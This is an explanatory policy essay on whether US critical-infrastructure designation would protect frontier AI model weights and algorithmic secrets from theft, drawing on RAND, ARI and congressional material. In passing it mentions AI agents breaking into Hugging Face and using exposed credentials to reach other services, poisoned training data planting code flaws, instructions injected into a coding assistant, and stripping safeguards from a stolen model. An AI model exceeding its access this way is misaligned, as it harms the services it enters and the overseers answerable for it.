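# Critical infrastructure protection and the secrecy of AI model weights

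## What infrastructure protection guards and what AI developers fear losing

Critical infrastructure protection is the body of law, agencies and partnerships through which a government tries to keep electricity, water, banking, hospitals and similar services running. People notice most failures of these services at once, and after a power outage the utility has done its job when it restores power. But the owner of a file may not learn for months that someone has copied it, because the original stays on the server and the services that depend on it keep running.

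For companies that build frontier AI models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their day), the weights file contains the model itself. In 2026, advocates and former officials in the United States argued that the government should, or eventually will, treat these companies as critical infrastructure, so it matters whether a system built to deal with power cuts can do anything about copied files.

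### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means keeping data from people who have no right to see or copy it. Integrity means keeping the data unaltered. Availability means keeping the data, or the service built on it, accessible when users need it.

An attacker breaks the confidentiality of an AI model by copying it out of the developer's network without permission, which is called exfiltration. An attacker can break its integrity by, for example, tampering with the training data so that the model writes computer code with a hidden flaw. *The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns of AI systems that seem to perform well while malicious code spreads through the services built on them. Availability fails when the data centre shuts down, which can result from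 violence as well as hacking. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, a CyberScoop news article from the same month, mentions Iranian drone attacks on Amazon data centres.

One intrusion can cause an outage, tamper with a model and steal its weights, and some defences, such as a login system that keeps strangers out, protect against all three. They differ in how they are detected. Customers report an outage within minutes, and tampering may come to light when the model gives strange answers. Theft doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the developer has to find traces in its own network records or wait for the copy to turn up somewhere else.

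### What the American definition covers

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress defined critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act, and most US policy still uses that definition. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, public health and safety, or any combination of these.

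Two parts of this wording make it easier for AI to qualify. The systems may be virtual, so a file of model weights can qualify as readily as a dam. The effect may be on security alone, so nobody has to show that homes would lose heat or hospitals would close.

"Incapacity or destruction" is narrower. A pipeline that its operator has had to shut down is incapacitated, and a transformer that has burnt out is destroyed. In both cases, the country suffers because it has to do without the asset. A stolen model is neither incapacitated nor destroyed. The theft may greatly harm national security, but the harm comes from somebody else having the model.

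It would be a mistake, though, to read the definition as a list of the harms that the government will protect against. Officials use it to decide which systems count. A developer could pass the test because banks and hospitals rely on its model and would be in trouble without it, and nothing in the definition would then stop an agency from helping that developer against spies. The wording causes more difficulty with a model that nobody relies on yet. A developer may hold an unreleased model, more capable than anything on the market and so more attractive to a thief, whose disappearance would interrupt no service at all. Its defenders would have to argue that losing it would itself debilitate the country, which is possible but harder. (Other laws define reportable incidents in their own terms, and those definitions raise a separate problem.)

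Congress also stated that the policy aims to keep any disruption of critical infrastructure "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible to the economy, to services and to national security. Thefts of AI models should be rare too, but "brief" and "geographically limited" are hard to apply to them, because the thief can keep the copy for good and send it anywhere.

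The emphasis of federal policy has shifted since 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes two approaches that the policy mixes. The first, asset protection, means finding the most important facilities and hardening them. This went badly in its early years. The Department of Homeland Security's list of key assets grew from 160 in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and included petting zoos and water parks. The second, resilience, means keeping the service going when some of its parts fail, through spare capacity, contingency plans and training. President Obama's 2013 directive leaned towards resilience, and President Biden's 2024 directive moved partly back towards protecting particular assets.

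Asset protection is the closer of the two to what an AI developer wants. A 2003 presidential directive, since replaced by one from 2013, referred to deliberate efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" infrastructure, and "exploit" could be stretched to cover theft. The current framework also covers integrity. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates infrastructure protection across the federal government, keeps a list of 55 national critical functions, and its definition of them includes "corruption" alongside disruption and dysfunction.

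Still, the people now in charge talk mostly about recovery. MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense* reports a May 2026 speech in which Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, said the goal is for organisations to recover quickly, not to prevent every incident. Some advocates of designating AI as critical infrastructure agree. SC Media's *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary by a security specialist, urges a shift from prevention towards rapid recovery and the protection of recovery data. This is sensible advice for a hospital under attack, but restoring data doesn't help a developer whose model weights have been stolen, because the developer still has its own copy.

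### What designation brings

Designation is an official decision that an industry or a firm counts as critical infrastructure. The United States has 16 designated sectors, including energy, water, financial services, dams, communications, information technology and the defence industry. Presidents set the list by directive. A 2021 law required the Department of Homeland Security to review the list, and the department considered adding space and the bioeconomy but did not formally recommend either.

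That review also produced a test for new sectors, which Americans for Responsible Innovation summarise. A proposed sector must be a coherent group with common functions, and its disruption must have debilitating effects. Its risks must also be poorly managed under existing rules, and it must stand to gain from the coordination that designation offers.

Each designated sector has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency. The Department of Energy leads for energy, the Treasury for finance, and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. Homeland Security, mostly through CISA, leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors. The U.S. Code's *Sector Risk Management Agencies* requires the lead agency to give owners and operators expertise specific to their sector and to support the sector's programmes. The agency's other duties under the Code include keeping the sector aware of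 threats and vulnerabilities, in real time where possible, and supporting incident management. The agency must also work with the Director of National Intelligence on what owners and operators need from the intelligence agencies, a duty that a company expecting foreign spies might value most.

From 2006, a federal advisory framework let companies and officials meet in confidence, exempt from the usual rules on open meetings. Homeland Security ended it in March 2025. CISA set up a successor, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026 for an initial two years, according to *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026). Companies can also get practical help, often free of charge. CyberScoop lists incident response, help with keeping operations going, security software and tailored threat intelligence, and the Congressional Research Service adds intrusion monitoring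 and vulnerability scans.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure imposes few obligations by itself. The Congressional Research Service describes the sectors as a framework for voluntary partnership, in which owners identify themselves as members and decide what to spend on their own security. Binding rules usually rest on other laws and often follow a disaster. The Transportation Security Administration had the power to regulate pipelines for years but preferred voluntary standards until 2021, when a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week. The agency then issued binding directives.

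Belonging to a sector will soon matter more, however, because a 2022 law known as CIRCIA directs CISA to require critical infrastructure firms to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA estimates that its draft rules would cover more than 300,000 organisations across the 16 sectors. Mondaq's *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, from September 2026, gave that autumn as the expected date for the final version.

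How much all this achieves is uncertain, and so is how well an AI sector would work. The Congressional Research Service found few rigorous studies of whether the partnerships work. It cites a 2013 study that found fewer than half of the sectors had an active community of members. Bob Kolasky, who formerly ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function.

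AI is not one of the sixteen sectors on CISA's official list, *Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, and the August 2026 proposal to add it starts from the fact that it lacks the status. Later news suggests that this had not changed by December. The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), published on 3 December, quotes a government statement that names AI developers, cloud companies and chip makers as one group and "our critical infrastructure providers" as another. A press statement is not a legal ruling, but officials would be unlikely to list the two groups separately if they had just merged them.

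An AI developer could come under the critical infrastructure system without a President having declared AI a sector. The information technology sector already includes software developers and service providers, and an AI company is arguably both. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. He also said he expects frontier models to come under the system one day, through a new sector or an existing one.

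### Model weights

The AI models at issue have two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the design of the calculation, which engineers fix before training. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they hold what the model has learned. Most later discussion of the weights builds on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024).

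RAND's analysts focused on the weights because they are so expensive to produce. A developer needs vast amounts of data, unpublished methods and a great deal of computing power to make them. RAND cite reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the structure of the weights, and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND put the cost at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words in which language models process text. At that rate, GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or over 11 trillion words. The figures are old now, and a thief with poor hardware would pay more, but the gap is too wide for either to matter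 much.

A stolen copy therefore gives the thief most of the original's value. In one respect it is more useful than the original, because the thief can use it without monitoring or restrictions. The copy does not come with the developer's customers or the staff who could build the next model, and it loses value as better models appear. The developer still has its own weights and can keep selling access to them, but it has lost exclusive control of the model and cannot decide who uses the copy or for what.

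RAND also saw some reasons for hope. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage, so a thief has to move an amount of data that network monitoring can detect. The developer's systems use the weights constantly, but hardly anyone needs to read them out in full, so engineers can put them behind interfaces that answer questions without releasing the file. However, commercial models have to be online for customers almost all the time, which limits how far a developer can isolate them. RAND studied theft and imitation of the weights. It called the integrity and availability of models important but left them outside the study, so the standard work on securing weights does not cover availability, the first aim of infrastructure protection.

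### Algorithmic secrets

The developer's other main secret is how to build such models well. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and know-how, such as a way of training that needs half the computing or a design that lets a model handle longer documents. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, calls them algorithmic insights. To show their value, it cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold each year. Someone who steals several years' worth of such methods can skip much of the work that produced them and can apply them to models that the victim has never built.

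These secrets are much harder to contain than weights. They are in code on researchers' laptops, in internal documents and chat messages, and in the memories of everyone who worked on them. An engineer who could never memorise terabytes of weights can easily remember the central idea of a new training method and tell it to an outsider. Systems that watch for large data transfers will not detect that kind of leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker might obtain algorithmic secrets. The experts they consulted rated spying through people, and weaknesses in the developer's own staffing and procedures, as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

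The two kinds of secret overlap a little, since someone who obtains a model's weights can infer some of the methods behind them, but protecting one does not secure the other. For example, a developer might keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose its best ideas when a researcher changes jobs.

### RAND's security levels

How secure model weights are depends on who might try to steal them, so the 2024 RAND study defined five security levels by the attacker that each should be able to stop. The levels range from SL1, for amateurs, to SL5, for the best-resourced operations that states can mount. Each level has a benchmark, a set of measures that together should be enough against that attacker.

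In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a matching scale for algorithmic secrets, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, and renamed the older levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish the two. Protecting a secret method requires suitable protection for the weights plus further measures. A developer can still choose different levels for weights and methods. The study gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2 because it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

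The lower insight levels are ordinary good practice. ISL3 is meant to protect against organised criminals and disloyal employees, and requires companies to classify data formally, run an insider-threat programme and segment their networks. At ISL4 and ISL5 the measures start to resemble those of a weapons laboratory. Researchers are vetted to government standards, work in isolated compartments in rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and face limits on their travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that companies could manage all this without government help, which is one reason the choice of government regime matters.

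Both scales rest more on judgement than on experiment. For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. Nobody has shown that a company at SL4 will withstand the attackers SL4 is supposed to stop. The levels are still useful as a common measure for working out which attacker, if any, a given form of government help would make a difference against.

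### Three ways to miss a theft

If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and left without damaging anything, an infrastructure protection regime could fail the developer in three ways.

Infrastructure protection could have the wrong purpose for securing model weights. If officials measure their success in hours of service lost, they will put their money and attention where outages are likely, and they will consider a developer a success if its model never went offline, even if its weights were stolen.

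The law may require operators to report an incident to an infrastructure protection agency, or allow the agency to intervene, only when a service stops or slows down. A theft of model weights might do neither, so the agency might never hear about it, or might hear about it and have no authority to act, however much its staff cared about secrecy.

The agency could also have the wrong tools. Even if its mandate covered secrecy and it learned of the theft within an hour, it might have little to offer except backups, spare sites and recovery plans.

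People who argue about designating AI as critical infrastructure often conflate these problems, but each can occur without the others and needs a different remedy. An agency concerned only with continuity of service may still pay for network monitoring that also detects theft. Congress could fix a statute's trigger by changing a few words, but that would not make the agency any better at counter-espionage. The statute makes it fairly easy to show that infrastructure protection exists to keep services running, but showing this settles only the question of purpose.

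## The case for protecting AI developers as critical infrastructure

People who want the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure point out that many other services use it. They argue that if hospitals, banks and the armed forces work with a few companies' models every day, the government has as much reason to protect those companies as to protect power stations. Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov make this case at greatest length in *The Invisible Backbone*, their report for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). They also worry about stolen weights, but their argument rests mostly on the risk of disruption to AI services.

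### What would count as the AI sector

Kelly and Maksimov define the AI sector as the organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose main purpose is to develop, train, deploy and run AI systems. They divide it into four parts. The "brains" are the models and the software for designing, training and testing them. The "brawn" is the data centres and their hardware. The "building blocks" are the design and manufacture of specialised chips, and "benefit delivery" covers the platforms customers use to access the models.

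The definition explicitly lists model weights among the sector's "brains", so an unreleased model would belong to the sector even if no bank or hospital used it yet. A narrower definition would leave that case unresolved. The definition also covers some outside infrastructure, such as on-site generators at AI data centres and the fibre-optic lines that connect the centres. Ordinary power stations and telephone networks would stay in their existing sectors.

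### Applying CISA's four criteria

Kelly and Maksimov then apply CISA's test for new sectors. Their definition is meant to satisfy the first criterion, coherence. To argue that disruption would be debilitating, the second criterion, they list who uses AI. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration use it to review drug applications, and the US military has used it for targeting in Iran. In a 2024 survey by Ernst & Young, 64 percent of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week.

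This is good evidence that institutions use AI, but weaker evidence that they depend on it. A drug reviewer who lost the software for a day would presumably just work more slowly. Banks have relied on AI to detect fraud for over a decade, as Kelly and Maksimov also point out, so the practice is older than the large language models whose developers they want to protect. The military examples are stronger, because a commander in the middle of an operation may not be able to wait for a service to return.

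On the remaining criteria, Kelly and Maksimov compare AI with space and the bioeconomy, which President Biden left off the list of critical infrastructure sectors in 2024. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense, and that the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough. Kelly and Maksimov reply that AI has no regulator adequate for its risks and that it faces threats no other sector does.

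Officials rejected space as a separate sector because it was spread across many existing ones, and the point about regulators does not address that objection. Kelly and Maksimov's central claim is that AI is spread across nearly all sectors. An official could accept everything they say about dependence and still conclude that each existing sector should protect its own AI.

The point about unusual threats is stronger, and it is the part of the case that involves secrecy. Kelly and Maksimov name four such threats: poisoned training data, theft of weights, distillation, and the reliance of many services on a few models. Distillation means sending a model many queries and training a new model on the answers, which gives the new model similar abilities without copying the weights. Theft and distillation are both ways of copying a model's abilities. Theft of valuable designs is older than AI,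 but few stolen designs could be put to use as quickly as a file of weights. Kelly and Maksimov use theft to help show that AI's risks are distinctive, and they use disruption to show that the risks are debilitating.

### Cascading failure

In a cascading failure, one breakdown causes others. Kelly and Maksimov describe two ways this could happen with AI.

One is through software. A handful of companies build the general-purpose "foundation models" that other firms use in their products, and they train them on overlapping data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this an "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that systems which share a model may fail together. An attacker who corrupted such a model could plant a flaw in the software of everyone who used it to write code. The closest case Kelly and Maksimov offer is from July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious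 instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The incident shows how far a single compromise can spread, though the attacker tampered with the tool that programmers install, not the model behind it.

An attacker could also cut off AI services through electricity or communications, without attacking a developer's own network. AI data centres depend on substations that are often lightly guarded and whose large transformers can take months or years to replace. Most data centres have only short-term backup power, and their traffic passes through a small number of exchange points.

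Data centres can also destabilise the grid if many in one region disconnect at once, because demand falls suddenly. The American Security Project's think tank report *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes how data centres unexpectedly disconnected from the Eastern and Texas grids, which led to changes in how the industry models and monitors such large users.

In the report's press statement, *ARI Calls for AI to be Designated as Critical Infrastructure*, Justice quotes Maksimov's warning that an attack on AI systems "could lead to the incapacitation of these sectors at once". The warning summarizes the argument fairly, and its wording is close to the "incapacity" of the 2001 statute, but neither cascade begins with a theft.

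### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Kelly and Maksimov give two cases as evidence that adversaries already target and use AI infrastructure. Shenzhen University in China used advanced Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Nobody stole model weights in either case.

The Gulf attack is the more serious. On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The American Security Project says three facilities were struck. AWS's own notice, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), reported direct hits on two sites in the United Arab Emirates and damage to one in Bahrain from a strike nearby. Amazon's statement in NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot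 In Next-Gen Warfare* matches the notice. NDTV also blames the cloud outages for a two-day closure of the Emirati stock market and for stranded air passengers, but the war itself is at least as likely to have caused both.

AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are separate data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections, so that a region can survive the loss of one. The Emirati region had three zones and the drones knocked out two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Several large banks, two payments firms and the delivery company Careem reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. AWS declined to comment on that claim.

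In mid-September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the data centres as still offline. Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reported that some customer data was permanently lost. According to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed that hub with cruise missiles, but this is weak evidence because Iran is a party to the war.

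The strikes show that a hostile state will attack data centres and that the damage can reach banks within hours. They are weaker evidence about AI developers, because they hit general cloud facilities and the reported failures were in ordinary services such as payments. The facilities were also abroad, where American designation might not have helped. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what security the US government owes to privately owned data centres in other countries. The strikes also affected only the availability of services.

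### What ARI recommend

Kelly and Maksimov want the President to designate AI as a sector in a national security memorandum, which would bring it under the incident reporting rules of CIRCIA. They expect the memorandum to do seven further things:

- assign AI a lead agency of its own, which would coordinate with the industry and build up expertise in government;
- add AI to the National Risk Management Plan, a summary for the President, every two years, of how the government is reducing risks to infrastructure;
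- empower the lead agency to develop security and resilience standards for everything from chips to delivery platforms;
- bring AI companies together with the other sectors they depend on or supply;
- identify the most important AI companies, so that the government can give them priority;
- direct the intelligence agencies to assess the risks to AI and share their findings with industry where the law permits;
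- let the lead agency coordinate powers such as the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to steer industrial production, in order to secure supplies and speed up construction.

They also want CISA and NIST to decide which systems belong in the sector, based on how advanced each system is, how people use it and what harm it could do. CISA and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would publish security baselines for AI data centres. Congress would have CISA set up a task force to audit the data centres' physical, cyber and personnel security and to develop enforceable standards with the companies. It would also fund research grants through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to create a market for security technology that does not yet exist at a reasonable price.

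Several of these measures would help a company guard against spies. A personnel audit might find employees with far more access than their jobs require. The research grants could pay for defences against side-channel attacks, in which an eavesdropper infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or sound. Still, the recommendations set no target for how well a developer should protect its weights, and "security and resilience standards" could mean either defences against a foreign intelligence service or better generators.

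Kelly and Maksimov also concede that AI companies have commercial reasons to protect their own intellectual property, but complain that this protection stops at the firm's perimeter. A company whose weights are stolen bears part of the damage itself, whereas its customers bear most of the damage from an outage that spreads, so the usual economic argument for government intervention is easier to make for outages. But it also applies to theft, since a developer does not bear the harm a foreign government might do with a stolen model, and few companies can hold off such a government alone.

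### Continuity of compute and rapid recovery

The American Security Project would designate less of the industry. It wants only the largest and most strategic AI data centres to become the seventeenth sector, under CISA. Its goal is "continuity of compute", or keeping these data centres running through attacks and accidents. Agencies and infrastructure operators now let AI systems work unsupervised, and they would stop operating if the data centres did. The Project therefore recommends more spare capacity, including designs that duplicate a whole facility's power, cooling and hardware.

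The proposal calls for at least $500 billion more for computing capacity by 2030 and $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences, a ratio of 250 to one. New data centres cost far more than guards and firewalls, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in priority, but theft is clearly a secondary concern. Better security in data centres might protect weights, but the designation would not cover the laptops and offices that hold many algorithmic secrets.

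Travis Rosiek's commentary for SC Media places the most emphasis on recovery. He argues that AI-driven attacks move too fast for defenders to investigate before they act, and expects that organisations may have to recover 20 times a day. Rosiek works for Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery products, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. His example also supports it poorly. He cites the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, carried out 17,600 actions over about four and a half days, and used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services. Restoring clean systems after this intrusion would not have taken back anything the agents had read.

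The former officials CyberScoop interviewed mainly predicted what the government will do. Bob Kolasky expects it to eventually designate companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators, as critical infrastructure, because every sector will rely on AI. Matt Hayden said designation recognises that a company is part of a function that the population and the economy depend on. Both men's reasons, like ARI's, concern dependence.

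They were less sure how this would work in practice. Hayden predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead. He said officials who tried to win separate status for space found it "as complicated as trying to find an owner". The Commerce and Treasury departments already have prominent roles in AI policy. Maksimov told CyberScoop that she favours CISA because it already coordinates across the whole government. Kolasky agreed that the agency is well placed, but said it was an open question whether its new framework for meetings with industry will work better than the one the administration scrapped.

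### How protection against outages could protect secrets

Most of these people, then, want to keep AI running. The best argument that their approach would also keep model weights secret is that saboteurs and spies take many of the same steps. Both have to get into the network, perhaps with a stolen password or through a careless supplier, and then widen their access without being noticed. They differ only at the end, when the saboteur breaks something and the spy copies it. Defenders who catch an intruder before that point stop the attack without needing to know which kind it was.

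Volt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, shows how similar the methods of sabotage and theft are. Montgomery (2026), a retired admiral, told a House subcommittee in April that the group had broken into American transport networks, energy grids and water utilities to lie dormant until Beijing chose to act. Preparing for sabotage in this way requires staying hidden for a long time, as spying does. According to the American Security Project, the group spent ten months inside a small utility in Massachusetts. An intruder with that long inside a developer's network could take three terabytes of weights at about ten gigabytes a day, which might not stand out in a busy data centre. A government team searching for dormant saboteurs might also find this thief. MeriTalk reports that CISA's proposed working group with infrastructure operators would examine where adversaries have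 already positioned themselves inside networks, and developers worried about theft would want the same information.

Vetting insiders and suppliers to prevent sabotage would also make theft harder. The American Security Project points out that a person with physical access to a data centre can steal intellectual property or wreck the servers, and that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with such access.

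A stolen model can also cause outages at other organizations. Kelly and Maksimov open their report with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that, according to the company, found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. They note that AI can help attackers while hospitals and utilities hurry to repair their systems, and they describe such models as targets for adversaries to "distill, replicate, and degrade". They don't connect these two points, but the points make a stronger case together. A thief with the weights of a model that is good at hacking could remove its safeguards and use it to attack hospitals. An agency responsible for keeping hospitals open would therefore have its own reason to guard the weights.

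This reasoning covers models that the public cannot use, which arguments from dependence tend to miss. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) includes a transcript in which the chairman, Andy Ogles, describes a model that was too dangerous for public release. About 50 large companies received it to find and fix flaws before adversaries did. Few services would have stopped if that model had disappeared, but a thief could have used it against many of them. However, the argument applies only to models with dangerous abilities, and only until similar abilities are freely available.

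### The main objection and the reply

Critics can accept all of this and still object that an agency that measures its success by continuity of service will prevent theft only by accident. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, wants the agency to concentrate on "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm. By that standard, a model that thousands of firms use would rank high and a more capable one still in testing would rank low, even though a spy might prefer to steal the unreleased model.

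The defender's attitude to intruders differs as well. An operator with a good spare site can afford to let some attacks succeed, because customers will hardly notice. A developer cannot take the same view of an attack on its weights, since one successful copy is enough. (Whether anything can then be done to limit the damage is a separate matter.)

Volt Typhoon also weakens the argument it illustrates. According to the American Security Project, CISA found that China had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. If the existing system took that long to find saboteurs in the sectors it was set up to protect, an AI developer should not expect it to find thieves quickly. Officials might also treat theft as less urgent than sabotage. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, argues that the Chinese campaigns are preparations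 for conflict and not routine espionage, according to Threat Beat's summary. An agency that agreed with him might well put the saboteurs first when it was short of staff, as CISA has been. CISA lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration, and *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reports that some 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances in September.

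The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, makes a broader criticism, calling critical infrastructure policy "simply unfit for any AI regulatory task". It argues that nearly anything can count as critical infrastructure, so the label gives officials little guidance on what to do. This lack of guidance is also a reason to doubt the system's protection against outages.

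Supporters of designation can reply that the government can choose the system's purpose. The 2001 definition determines only who qualifies, so a presidential memorandum on AI could make theft a priority from the start. Some people responsible for infrastructure already treat copying as their concern. Hendrix records that Ogles, whose subcommittee oversees infrastructure protection, listed "adversarial distillation" among the national security risks before it. In April 2026 the White House told federal agencies to share information with companies about large-scale distillation of American models. Kelly and Maksimov cite that instruction to support their case, but the government gave it without designating anything, which suggests that some help against copying doesn't require designation.

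The reply is convincing for the early stages of an intrusion, when good defences work against any intruder. It is weaker for the last stage, when a thief copies the weights without interrupting any service. To cover that stage, the President would have to write theft into the memorandum and give the lead agency tools for dealing with it. Kelly and Maksimov's recommendations would allow this but don't require it, so an agency could carry out all seven tasks they list without checking whether anyone had copied a developer's weights.

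## The case for treating theft of weights as a secrecy problem with its own rules

If an infrastructure agency could do everything its supporters ask and still miss a theft of model weights, perhaps such thefts belong under a different kind of law. On this view, a frontier developer has much the same problem as a weapons laboratory and needs rules written to keep secrets. The argument below is a reconstruction that draws on several writers, not all of whom would accept its conclusion.

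### The mismatch argument

1. Infrastructure law protects a function. The government counts a system as vital because of what the country would suffer if it stopped working.
2. Theft leaves the function intact. The developer still has its weights, and its customers notice nothing.
3. The harm comes from what the thief can now do with the copy.
4. An agency that measures its success by uptime can therefore succeed while the secret is lost.

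Anyone persuaded by this will want separate rules for weights, and a regulator whose main question is whether somebody has copied them.

The claim that infrastructure law protects a function rests on the 2001 definition of critical infrastructure and on officials' emphasis on recovery. It describes the system's behavior more accurately than it describes what the law permits, since officials may still help defend against spies.

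Known cases support the claim that theft leaves the function intact, although they involve methods rather than weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written shortly before the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, describes two. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its designs, and in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The article mentions no interruption of service in either case. It is mainly about "internal models", which companies are still testing or use only for their own research, so there are no outside customers who could lose service.

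The same article gives the fullest account of what a thief could do. China's armed forces could use a stolen model, and its hackers could use one to find unknown flaws in software. Chinese developers could use it to generate training data for their next models. They could also distil its abilities into smaller models that need fewer chips, and so get round American export controls. These are forecasts, and the article gives no example of a government exploiting stolen frontier weights. Its nearest precedent is from telecommunications, where the Justice Department accused Huawei in 2020 of using stolen trade secrets to cut its research costs.

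The forecast about hackers complicates the argument, because a stolen model used against power or water systems would eventually leave people without service. But the victim would be a utility, and its regulator would learn of the theft only by tracing the attack back to the stolen model.

The last step in the argument shows only that an agency could keep every service running and still lose the weights, not that this is likely. It also doesn't show that weights need their own rules, because the government might instead tell the infrastructure agency to guard secrets as well.

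An article in The Cipher Brief also warns about the theft of internal models, but it recommends that the President designate "AI and Advanced Computing" as a critical infrastructure sector. The lead agency would coordinate federal help and offer security services designed for AI developers, as the Department of Energy does for electricity companies through a programme that shares information about cyber threats. The article also recommends that officials find out what internal models can do before Chinese hackers do, and that intelligence agencies warn companies when a foreign state is targeting them. People who agree about what a thief would do with the weights can still disagree about designation, because they differ over whether an agency set up to prevent outages can learn to catch spies or would always put preventing outages first.

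### Treating models as state secrets

The most demanding alternative comes from Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) compares leading AI companies to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons laboratories, and proposes three tiers of regulation. Low-risk models would stay unregulated apart from minimal disclosure. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to undergo safety evaluations and publish information about them, while the state enforced secrecy for especially sensitive assets such as weights and new algorithms. For high-risk models, a new classification system would make the models and the methods of building them state secrets. Government auditors would check the data centres, and staff would need federal vetting, clearance and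 continuous security training.

A model's tier would depend on abilities such as autonomous decision-making, strategic planning and resisting attempts to change its goals. Unreleased models could qualify too, because nobody would have to show that a bank or hospital relied on them.

Arnold complains that the government now mostly catches spies after they have got in. His evidence of weak security is worrying, but not all of it concerns secrecy. He cites a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI that described how attackers could reconstruct a small model's design from its hardware's power consumption. The report also described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and stricter vetting of researchers would do little to stop those. Arnold seems to recognise the overlap between secrecy and infrastructure protection, since he would give CISA a seat on the task force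 that sorts models into tiers.

His plan has drawbacks that he only partly addresses. He says that secure data centres take years to build while models improve within months, so the strictest rules might come too late for several generations of models. Requiring clearances would also exclude researchers who couldn't get one, presumably including many foreign nationals. And he doesn't explain how a company would sell access to a state secret. Customers would probably get only the model's replies, as they do now with most commercial frontier models, but the weights would still have to sit on machines that the public can reach.

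### Section 1513

Congress has already passed a narrower law along these lines. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets policy for the Pentagon, took effect on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then amend the procurement rules, or take similar action, to require contractors to follow the framework.

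The section applies to an AI system and all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data and "details of any methods and algorithms used to develop such system". It therefore covers algorithmic secrets as well as weights, which few proposals for designation do explicitly.

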